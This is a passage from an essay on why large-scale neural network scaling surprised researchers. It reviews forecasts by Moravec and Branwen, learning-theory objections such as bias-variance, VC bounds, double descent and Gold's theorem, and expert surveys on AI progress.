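Branwen explains why a model might have to learn so much to predict text. A network makes most of its early progress by learning spelling and common words, and improves later by learning what is rarer and harder. A model that always works out whether "he" or "she" is correct gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses at random. Keeping track of who is dead in a story, or of whether ice cream melts in a freezer, improves prediction even less. Much of what people call reasoning therefore lies in the last small fraction of the loss.

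This argument includes no estimate of what the last fraction would require. It might take more text than exists, or models too large for anyone to build. For that reason Branwen had found the argument unconvincing, though logically impeccable, and compared it to a magic trick. He had been highly sceptical of the scaling hypothesis when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and conceded in 2020 that its advocates had been right. Even then he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when the abilities would appear. He extrapolated that predicting text as well as a human would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that level in 2027, though he called the calculation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the doubling to stop.

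GPT-2, released in 2019, gave the argument its first real support. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could attempt tasks such as question answering and summarising without special training. Adding "tl;dr" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article made it write a sort of summary. The results were often poor, but more importantly, they improved as the model grew.

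### The cool reception of GPT-3

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release in May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger and enthusiastic GPT-2 user, called it a disappointment. The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been an advance because people had not known how much a bigger transformer could do. Now everyone knew, so the GPT-3 paper was "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020".

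On one set of language tests, giving GPT-3 a single worked example helped, but further examples added little. On many other tests, the gains from size had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, with scores still well below those of smaller models that had been fine-tuned (given extra training on the task). In practical work, spending a few days preparing examples for fine-tuning was usually more worthwhile than putting examples in the prompt. These limits led one writer to predict, "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred".

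That prediction failed. Most people who use language models now just tell them what they want, although developers first fine-tune the models to follow instructions. Yet in the same post, nostalgebraist picked out an experiment that OpenAI had mentioned only briefly. The researchers gave GPT-3 an invented verb, "farduddle", with a definition (to jump up and down really fast), and it wrote a sensible sentence using the word. GPT-3 succeeded in all six trials of this kind. Though disappointed, nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the benchmark results and wanted to see the new ability tested properly.

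Branwen's 2022 sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, presents disappointment as the consensus at the time and says that within half a year researchers were claiming to have predicted the result all along. There is little evidence for a consensus. The most popular reply to the blog post argued instead that GPT-3 had confirmed a prediction made in the GPT-2 paper.

A year later, nostalgebraist set out a more careful doubt in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post accepted that loss would keep falling with scale, that it might fall all the way to the natural unpredictability of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But it was still unproved that models would become smarter fast enough to matter. Scaling would be important if a noticeable gain took ten times the compute, but not if it took 10^100 times. GPT-3 with worked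 examples did about as well on most tests as a fine-tuned BERT, a model 500 times smaller, so perhaps the extra size had mainly made existing abilities easier to reach. Nostalgebraist expected future models to be useful but banal, weak at abstract reasoning and no smarter in kind than GPT-2.

Models have exceeded that forecast by solving open research problems. They also had extra training on problems with checkable answers, so their success doesn't clearly show what size alone would have done. The post's complaint about measurement still holds. A larger model that does better on a prompted task may have become better at the task itself, or only at guessing which task the prompt means.

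### Who would pay

Earlier writers mostly considered it unlikely or absurd that anyone would fund AI at large scale. In 1998, Moravec thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He expected AI to have to wait until the hardware was cheap.

Hanson challenged the theory by asking why, if computing power set the pace, the field shouldn't dismiss nearly all its researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with invented but plausible figures. A thousand researchers on ordinary workstations would get human-level AI in year 20. For the same money, ten researchers could have $10 million machines each and enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could make all the necessary discoveries. Hanson's proposal looks a good deal like what OpenAI later did, though with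 a larger staff. Moravec also mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might choose to give its researchers far more computing power, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

Even after GPT-3, other organisations were slow to invest in scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* recorded that 152 days after the announcement, no other organisation had produced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. Branwen attributed this to different beliefs about scaling. OpenAI was betting on a strong form of the hypothesis, in which a suitable simple network only has to grow. DeepMind held a weak form, in which researchers must first invent the brain's components one by one and can then enlarge each of them. Five months is a short time to plan and train a very large model, so the lack of comparable models is weaker evidence than Branwen thought. By 2022 Google and DeepMind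 had both built models larger than GPT-3.

### How much credit Moravec deserves

Moravec's forecasts have since become a test case for whether anyone can predict AI from computing power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010, and calls this way of forecasting a trick that never works. He objects that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that intelligent machines will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that machines may differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy, and that how much computation they need depends on how much their builders understand.

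Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he had misrepresented Moravec's forecast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano traced the date to a sentence in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote there that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano read the book as expecting transformative AI between those dates, with wide margins of error. Branwen, citing the later paper, said that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky replied that the paper came ten years after the book, and that Moravec might have been revising a forecast that had started to look bad.

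The hardware part of Moravec's forecast held up well. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. In 2020 a single Nvidia A100 chip, nominally priced at $10,000, came very close to that speed in high-precision arithmetic and far exceeded it at the lower precision that neural networks use.

But the Virginia Tech machine did not think, and more time on it would not have changed that without a suitable program. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, asked whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that rearranged its users' sentences, could compete with GPT-3 at any size. According to figures Christiano gave for chess, a modern program could win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware cut the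 cost of that computing by well over a thousandfold. Hardware looks like the main cause of progress on that comparison, but much less so when the standard is 2015 play, which the old programs could not practically reach on any machine.

Moravec's figure also omits training. He estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but a modern model needs far more computing to train than to answer a question. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A computer doing 100 trillion operations per second, the full human equivalent in his 1998 estimate, would have needed about a century to complete it.

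Large errors like this have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg told Moravec in 1998 that the brain might need a hundred times more computing power than he allowed. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec assumed, a hundredfold error delays the date by less than seven years. Moravec deserves credit for seeing that computing power was scarce and roughly when it would become cheap. He deserves much less credit for his method, since his date could be about right even if he was wrong about several other things.

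### Prophets who were wrong

People reread Moravec because scaling worked. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that nobody in 2010 would have predicted the coming decade except a few "diehard connectionists" (believers in neural networks), and lists Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Moravec fits that list badly, given his remark about neural networks and robots. The list also leaves people out, which is a bigger problem.

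Suppose that in 1990 a hundred researchers each picked one of ten research routes at random, and each route got ten backers. If only one route succeeded, its ten backers would look prescient without having had any special insight. To judge whether those ten deserved a hearing, a historian would also have to read the other ninety and check whether their arguments looked any worse at the time. Nobody has made that comparison on a large scale for AI, and hindsight makes it hard to do fairly.

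People also choose selectively from the predictions within a single text. Moravec's 1998 paper presented single-electron transistors and quantum dots as likely successors to the ordinary transistor. Nearly thirty years later the industry still relies on ordinary transistors, but admirers of the paper seldom mention this. Branwen has been more open about his own misses. In 2022 he predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT appeared that November, and he later marked the prediction as his most important wrong one.

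In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), prepared for an interview, Branwen asks what a reader in 1988 should have looked for before siding with one roboticist against the leaders of the field. Measurements would have been a better guide than confidence. By 1998 Moravec could list what vision programs had achieved at 1, 10 and 100 MIPS, and by 2017 Hestness's curves covered four kinds of task. Such evidence was available before anyone knew the outcome, but it was not conclusive, because many improving curves flatten and even Branwen had expected these to.

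### What nobody wrote down

Scaling counts as a rejected alternative if researchers passed over a proposal specific enough to act on. By that test, it had been rejected by 2017 at the latest, although researchers ignored Hestness's findings rather than refuting them. The case is less clear for the 1970s. Moravec had identified computing power as the missing resource but had no particular system to use it for, and McCarthy's objection was fair given what either of them could show.

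Nobody seems to have thought of some parts of the story in advance. None of the early advocates described the transformer. Branwen suspects that older recurrent networks would have worked too, at greater expense, in which case the transformer mainly made a known approach cheaper. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, nobody in June 2020 expected diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, to become the leading method of image generation so quickly.

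Researchers had already seen something similar to learning from examples in the prompt. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind had found that a network with memory, trained by reward on a series of related tasks, starts to learn new ones without further changes to its parameters. This surprised them, and Botvinick concluded that in such systems "it's something that just happens". Apparently nobody then predicted that training on ordinary text would have the same effect, or how large the model would need to be. Even in December 2020, with GPT-3 available to study, Branwen found almost no researcher willing to say which abilities a model ten or a hundred times larger would have.

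Abilities also arrived in a surprising order. Moravec expected machines to follow the order in which the brain evolved, learning to see and move before they could reason. Instead, language models learned to write essays and computer programs while robots still struggled with housework.

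## Why theory and small experiments counted against scale

Researchers who doubted scale in the 1980s and 1990s had theorems and experiments to support them. Most of the theorems were correct, but they misled people because their assumptions about data, computers and training did not hold for the networks that later succeeded.

### Bias and variance

A flexible model can learn the noise in its training examples as well as the underlying pattern. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) used this familiar concern to argue against general-purpose neural networks.

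Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For one particular input, let f be a network's answer, f̄ the average answer over all the samples, and g the best possible answer. Then

average of (f − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the networks' average answer is from the best answer. The second is the variance, which measures how much their answers depend on the sample each was trained on. If the best answer is 5 and three networks answer 4, 6 and 8, their average is 6. The squared bias is 1, the variance is 2.67 and the average squared error is 3.67.

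A small network can represent few functions, so its bias is high. A larger one has less bias but, by this argument, more variance. More examples reduce the variance, but Geman and colleagues thought that hard problems would need far more than anyone could collect. They wrote that a training set large enough for a machine to learn to read any legible handwriting "exists only in theory". Faster computers would not help, because they would not supply the missing examples.

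They illustrated the problem with 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people. They trained each network on 200 digits and flipped a fifth of the pixels to make the task harder. As they added units, the bias fell and the variance generally rose. On clean digits, a simple program with some built-in knowledge beat the network. The program compared each new digit with stored examples, ignored shifts in position and gave little weight to small distortions. They concluded that researchers should build the important structure into a machine, and perhaps let experience tune it later.

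They were right that general-purpose learners need enormous numbers of examples, but they wrongly assumed that nobody would ever have enough. The web supplied them, and Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens for every parameter. The advice to build in structure held up for twenty years. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 applied the same small detectors across the whole picture, so it did not have to learn separately what a cat's ear looks like in each position. But transformers assume much less about images, and Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) report in *Should attention be all we need?* that transformers now regularly outperform the older kind of network at vision.

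### The VC bound

Statistical learning theory studies when a low error on the training data guarantees a low error on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical answer depends on the capacity of the whole class of models that a learning program could return. For two-way classification, the usual measure of capacity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points on a page in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row, but they can't divide any set of four points in all sixteen ways. The VC dimension of straight lines on a page is therefore 3.

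Let m be the number of training examples, d the VC dimension and δ the risk of an unlucky sample. If the training and test examples come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √([d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m)

With 1.2 million examples, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ at 5%, the added term is 0.086. A model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong will then get at most about 14% of new ones wrong. That limit is useful, but the added term grows with d and passes 1 when d reaches about 37% of m. Beyond that point, the formula's upper limit on the error rate is over 100%, which is uninformative.

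AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had about 50 parameters for each of its 1.2 million training images. Capacity grows with the number of parameters, so a bound based on VC dimension could not have given a useful guarantee for a network that large. The comparison is rough, because the VC dimension is not the same as the number of parameters and AlexNet chose among 1,000 labels instead of two.

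The theorem is true, but it covers the worst case across every model in the class and every possible source of data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far ordinary training is from that worst case. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training photograph and 86% of new ones correctly. They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on the same photographs with random labels. It again fitted every training example, but did no better than guessing on new photographs. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels.

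The VC bound depends only on the class of models, the number of examples and the chosen risk that the bound is wrong. All of these were the same for the true labels and the random ones, so the bound gave no useful guarantee either for the network that had learned something or for the one that had learned nothing. The lack of a guarantee is therefore no evidence that a network will fail, although the doubters had treated it as a prediction of failure.

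Practitioners trained large networks with regularisation, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions, but these did not help enough to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on new photographs from 86% to 89% by switching on two of the usual techniques. They also point to an exception in the old theory, a bound that Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 for one type of network. It depended on the size of the weights and not on how many there were, but it did not apply to the networks in these experiments.

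### Double descent

If capacity doesn't decide how well a model handles new data, training must somehow find a good solution among the many that fit the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied how this happens as models grow. In one experiment, they trained a simple model on 10,000 handwritten digits and gradually added features, each with one adjustable coefficient. The error on new digits first fell and then rose, as textbooks predicted. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training digit and was useless on new ones. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below that of the best small model. This pattern is called double descent.

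At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so training produces whatever solution fits, however erratic. With more features, many solutions fit, and training leads to one with small coefficients, which tends to be smooth. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by drawing curves through ten points. A curve made from 40 features had coefficients with an overall size of 695, while one made from 4,000 features had an overall size of 159 and looked much smoother. More parameters make a model more erratic up to the peak, as the trade-off between bias and variance had seemed to imply they always would. Beyond the peak, the training method matters more than the parameter count.

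Researchers could miss this for several reasons. The peak is narrow, and statisticians nearly always used regularisation, which flattens it. Practitioners stopped training once the error on new data stopped improving, which also hides it. People who used models like the one in the digit experiment chose them because they needed little computation with few features, so they had no reason to try many.

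Some researchers did see double descent early. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to forerunners from 1989 onward, the first of them in physics journals. Geman and colleagues may have seen it too. The variance of their networks dipped at the largest sizes, which they attributed to incomplete training and early stopping. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb (examples multiplied by categories), the peak for 200 digits in ten categories would come at 2,000 parameters. Geman and colleagues' largest network, with 24 hidden units, was past that point, at about 6,400 parameters, but early stopping makes it hard to tell whether the dip was the second descent.

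Double descent only partly fixes the theory. By the same rule of thumb, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit all of ImageNet, which would put AlexNet on the classical side of the peak. The rule can't be exact, though, since the network that memorised nearly all the random ImageNet labels was far smaller. Large language models are a different case, because they are usually trained on most of their text no more than a few times and don't fit it perfectly.

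Sterkenburg and colleagues find a deeper gap in the newer explanations. Classical theory has theorems that connect a simple class of models to reliable predictions. According to these newer explanations, training selects a simple individual model, but no comparable theorem shows that such a model will predict well. It will predict well if the world is simple in the same sense, but that is an assumption. Belkin and colleagues prove a bound for noise-free data, though it is useful only if the true function is smooth. So in 2026 researchers knew that very large networks generalise but could not fully explain why.

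### Getting stuck

Another objection was that a large network might be impossible to train well. Training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small step reduces the loss further even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Some other learning methods have convex loss functions, which have no such inferior minima, so their users could prove that training would find the best solution.

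Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks the lack of theoretical guarantees counted for far too much. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he writes that the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He adds that engineers built the steam engine without waiting for thermodynamics, the theory that later explained it.

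The fear of local minima had some basis in the small networks that people could train at the time. Belkin and colleagues found that training such networks was very sensitive to the random starting values. To get orderly results, they had to start each network from the parameters of a smaller one already trained. Larger networks, past the peak, usually reached almost zero training error from a random start. The networks in Zhang's experiment had not got stuck either, since they fit random labels perfectly. Larger networks had less trouble with local minima, but researchers had met the problem in small ones and assumed it would get worse with size.

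### Two impossibility proofs

Two results from the 1960s seemed to set firmer limits. The first concerned the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. It can't answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. If it answers yes to each input alone, both weights exceed t. If it answers no when both are off, t is at least zero. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds t, so it wrongly answers yes when both are on.

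Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). According to Fishman and Hancox-Li, the central result was that a perceptron could not compute certain quantities unless it was connected to every input. Rosenblatt's followers had limited the connections to keep the model similar to real neurons. Adding layers was another way around the limits, but critics dismissed it as computationally intractable. Minsky and Papert were also pessimistic about layers, but presented this as an intuition for others to check. In the 1980s, backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust every parameter in every layer, made multilayer networks practical to train. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that today's networks almost always have the full connections that the proof required. The proofs still hold, but the judgement that the alternatives were impractical was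 wrong.

The second result came from *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), in which E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that hears grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right language. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a family that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

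Suppose a learner can identify every finite language. A malicious teacher presenting an infinite language repeats a few of its sentences until the learner settles on the language that contains only those. The teacher then adds another sentence, repeats the enlarged set until the learner settles again, and continues this forever. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

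Linguists used the theorem to argue that children must be born knowing much about grammar, which seemed to imply that a machine could not learn a language from text alone. But a language model only has to give roughly the right probability to the next word, and it can keep improving indefinitely without ever settling on an exact grammar. The people who write its training text also don't choose their sentences to deceive it. Gold himself suggested that the order of sentences might be restricted in real life. James Horning's 1969 Stanford thesis provided the main answer to the objection two years after the theorem, by showing that a learner can succeed with a broad family of probabilistic grammars if sentences occur as often as the grammar predicts.

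### Two curves that cross

The doubters' experiments are harder to fault than their use of the theorems, because even a well-run small experiment can favour the wrong method. In an invented example, two methods perform the same task. One uses structure that researchers supplied by hand, and its error rate is 0.20 + 0.3C^−0.3, where C is compute as a multiple of that used in the smallest experiment. The 0.20 comes from whatever the researchers got wrong or left out, and more compute does not reduce it. The other method is general, with an error rate of 0.9C^−0.1.

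| Compute (C) | Error of the hand-structured method | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 27.5% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 45.1% |
| 100,000 | 20.9% | 28.5% |
| 1 million | 20.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 million | 20.2% | 18.0% |

The hand-structured method is still ahead after a millionfold increase in computing. The general method overtakes it just below a three-millionfold increase, and is clearly better by ten-millionfold. If the price of computing halves every two years and budgets stay the same, the general method takes about 43 years to catch up, so a researcher could compare the two fairly for a whole career and always find the hand-structured method ahead.

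Small experiments like those of Geman and colleagues couldn't have settled whether the general method would overtake the hand-structured one. A careful researcher might have noticed that the general method's error falls faster, by 21% between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, compared with 14% for the hand-structured method. This difference favours the general method long before it takes the lead. But the same early results are nearly as consistent with a general method whose error rate is 0.21 + 0.69C^−0.152, which can't fall below 0.21 and never catches up. The two possible curves for the general method stay within two percentage points of each other up to 1,000 units. Geman and colleagues tested their networks on 600 digits, and at such high error rates a test of that size has a standard error of nearly two points.

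In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that could use more computing, chiefly search and learning, had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. In 1997 a program using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton explained that researchers plan as though the computing available to them will stay constant. This is almost true during a single project, when adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, however, computing becomes far cheaper, and the added knowledge can even make it harder to use the extra computing.

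Like Stanford with his historical cases, Sutton gives only examples that fit his argument. His essay also acknowledges very little human knowledge in the winning methods, although the detectors in AlexNet were a form of it.

### A trap for general methods

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern Branwen argues that when computers are weak and data are scarce, a researcher can always do better by building in some prior knowledge, which Branwen calls the "sweet shortcut". The most general method therefore looks worst at first. It loses contests, and as a result it loses money and talent and improves more slowly than it could have. Its poor record then makes any forecast based on future computing power sound like wishful thinking.

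An impressive demonstration on a supercomputer would have justified the expense, but to find the right techniques, researchers would first have had to run many failed prototypes on that supercomputer. This changed only when hardware became so cheap that researchers needed almost nobody's permission to use it. By then so much unused computing power had built up that progress looked sudden. Branwen thinks that if researchers had known the techniques from the start, they would have seen gradual improvement from the 1980s onward.

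He concludes that no single change could have brought the success forward by decades. Someone else would have pointed out the perceptron's limits if Minsky had not, and there would have been little to use backpropagation on if someone had invented it in the 1950s. Researchers had plenty of ideas but could not tell which were good without running them.

This explains how sensible people could stay wrong for a long time, but it doesn't help anyone choose which method to back. A general method with no future would also lose its early contests and funding, and its supporters could blame a lack of computing power too. Branwen sees this difficulty. He says he is usually willing to accept what a trend on a graph implies, but he can't remember any graph of neural networks' performance that he should have believed.

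### Why making networks bigger often failed

The invented curves flatter the general method in one respect, because they assume that it works at every size. Many older networks did not. Scaling works only when several things are right at once:

1. The training goal has to keep rewarding a better grasp of the data. Predicting the next word does this, because there is nearly always some rarer regularity left to learn. Sorting photographs into categories may reward only the few details that separate one category from another.
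2. The data have to contain patterns at many levels of difficulty, and each pattern has to recur in enough different forms that learning it is easier than memorising the examples.
3. The network's design has to be able to represent those patterns, and signals have to pass through all its layers without fading away or blowing up.
4. The optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, has to stay stable and keep making progress throughout a long run.
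5. The hardware and software have to carry out the whole computation across many chips, and someone has to be able to pay for it.

Many early attempts failed to meet the third condition. Older networks often used units with an S-shaped response whose slope is never more than a quarter. During training, the error signal travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by that slope and by the weights. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal at least a millionfold, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights make up for it. If the weights are too large, the signal grows out of control.

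Better units did not fully solve the problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained two plain image networks, one with 20 layers and one with 56. The deeper network did worse even on the training data, which showed that it was harder to train, not that it was overfitting. They fixed this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give signals a direct path through the network. According to Branwen, researchers had already introduced residual networks in the 1980s, to no effect.

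That is to be expected if all five conditions have to hold. Suppose a laboratory has an independent, even chance of getting each one right. It will see scaling work one time in 32. In the other 31 cases, a bigger network will disappoint, and the laboratory won't be able to tell from the result which part was at fault. A team that solved one of the problems could easily have concluded that its solution was useless. A mistake can also stay hidden in small models and ruin large ones. For example, if a bug leaks a little information about the next word into the input, a small model may fail to exploit it while a large one learns to rely on it instead of learning to predict the word properly.

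"Just make it bigger" was a much less obvious idea than it now appears. Anybody could try it cheaply at a small scale, and many people did, but it often didn't work.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel, but the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did one thing at a time. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, happened to suit neural networks well. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker notes, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

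A forecaster who studied only the algorithms would have missed this, since the decisive improvement came from an industry that served other customers. Other methods may also have lost out because they didn't suit the available hardware, though nobody can yet identify which. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention spiking networks, in which units respond only when their inputs change, as real neurons do. These networks use much less energy but have never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard chips.

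### Whether the doubters should have known better

LeCun and Branwen disagree about how much blame the doubters deserve. LeCun believes the evidence was ample and people ignored it because they preferred methods they could prove things about, while Branwen believes convincing evidence could not have existed until computing was cheap.

LeCun is right about the theorems. None of them showed that large networks would fail, and several of the answers came early: Horning's in 1969, the first double descent curves in 1989, and Bartlett's bound in 1998. But LeCun's evidence was that neural networks already worked on the problems of the day, such as reading postal codes. That was a good reason to keep using them, but a much weaker reason to expect a network thousands of times larger to write essays.

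Branwen's case is stronger for the experiments, though it goes too far. Researchers could have measured how fast a general method was improving even if it looked bad in every fair comparison. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories proposed a way to do this. They trained classifiers, including neural networks, on small samples, fitted a curve to the errors and used it to predict which classifier would do best on the full data. They wanted to avoid wasting expensive computer time on poor candidates. The same procedure could have produced the sort of graph Branwen was looking for, at least for growing amounts of data.

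Such a graph would have justified some money for larger tests and some probability, though not great confidence, that neural networks would eventually outperform the alternatives. In 1995 it was reasonable to think that neural networks were a poor choice for most practical tasks, but not that mathematics had ruled out large ones.

The excuse also weakened with time. Doubters in 1992 had only small networks to go on. By the end of 2019, as Branwen wrote in *2019 News*, scaling was still working far beyond the sizes at which critics had expected it to break down. After seeing networks pass one predicted limit after another, doubters needed a new reason to expect the next one to hold.

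## What surveys and interviews of experts recorded

Surveys record the views of many more researchers than essays and theorems do, and they record them before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't improve the answers. Experts' answers about which research routes were promising can show that they knew of scaling and gave it little weight, while their answers about dates can show that they expected slower progress than they got, but not why.

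### Müller and Bostrom's list of routes

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013, in the months after a neural network won the ImageNet contest, and 170 replied. They invited participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person), members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the field's most cited authors.

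Respondents were asked which approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
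| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |

Researchers in 2012 had the ingredients of scaling in mind. Neural networks, hardware and data ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, each chosen by more than a third of respondents. But each was a separate option, and scaling means using all three together. The share of respondents who chose all three could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%, and would be about 5% if the choices were independent.

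Respondents who ticked an approach did not necessarily expect it to work soon. Their median date for a 50% chance of such a machine was 2040, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Even those who favoured neural networks apparently saw no reason in 2012 to give an earlier date.

Almost a third of respondents (32.5%) thought a completely unknown method might be among the main contributors. That is unusually direct evidence that experts doubted their own list, but it doesn't mean they gave an unknown method a 32.5% probability. Respondents could tick any number of boxes, and both someone who gave an unknown method a 10% chance and someone who gave it 90% could tick this one.

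The answers should also be treated with caution. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two chose "never" for the year by which the machine would have a 10% chance of existing. Unless many of the 30 skipped the later question, they did not mean the earlier answer literally. Müller and Bostrom themselves put little weight on the list, which they had included partly to make people think about what such a machine would require before naming a date.

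### Cremer's interviews about deep learning

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3 appeared. She collected their reasons, which tick-box surveys do not record. The interviews were about whether deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) could lead to high-level machine intelligence. Cremer defined this as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

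The experts disagreed strongly. Optimists tended to emphasise scale, and pessimists the need for new insights. One pessimist dismissed the expectation of continued progress as "blind faith unsupported by facts". One optimist thought incremental work, such as training networks on code from GitHub, would lead all the way to superintelligence. That optimist had in mind a different network design from the one that succeeded, but training on code soon produced useful programming assistants.

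Between them, the interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning. Optimists and pessimists both appealed to the same five areas to support their views:

- abstraction, or forming general concepts from particular cases
- generalisation, or coping with situations unlike the training data
- causal models that explain why things happen
- planning, and whether it would emerge from training
- intervention, or learning by acting on the world as well as observing it

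Some of the 40 limitations disappeared almost at once. One was that models could not build and parse sentences well enough using the rules of grammar, but GPT-3 was writing grammatical prose within months of the last interview. Planning took longer, but models that often finish a day's programming work must be able to organise many steps. Models that solve open research problems in mathematics can also handle abstraction, at least in that field.

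Generalisation and causal understanding are harder to judge. A model trained on much of the internet has seen something similar to most test questions, so a right answer may not show that it can handle questions unlike any it has seen. Deep learning also needs far more data than people do. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a child learns to speak fluently from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer.

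The optimists did not clearly win, because a pessimist could count the trial-and-error training of reasoning models, a limited form of intervention, as one of the missing insights. The interviews show that the doubters had thought about scaling. They rejected the claim that it would produce general intelligence and had in mind specific abilities they thought it would not supply. Cremer interviewed too few people to measure how common each opinion was.

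### Asking directly whether scaling is enough

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, comes closest to a vote on scaling. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Only 17% agreed that, with the compute and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP.

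The statement assumed the resources would be available, so respondents were judging what the technique could do, not whether anyone would pay for it. They also knew exactly what the technique was, and most of them rejected it.

Still, the statement referred to "practically any important problem", so even someone who expected scaling to solve nine out of ten such problems would have had to disagree. The deadline is the end of the century, so no event has yet proved the majority wrong. The result shows that few researchers held the strongest view of scaling in 2022, but it doesn't show how much the rest expected scaling to achieve.

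Respondents to the survey also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On average, they thought 47% would agree with the statement, nearly three times the real figure. A large majority wanted NLP to draw more on neighbouring fields, but respondents greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues did.

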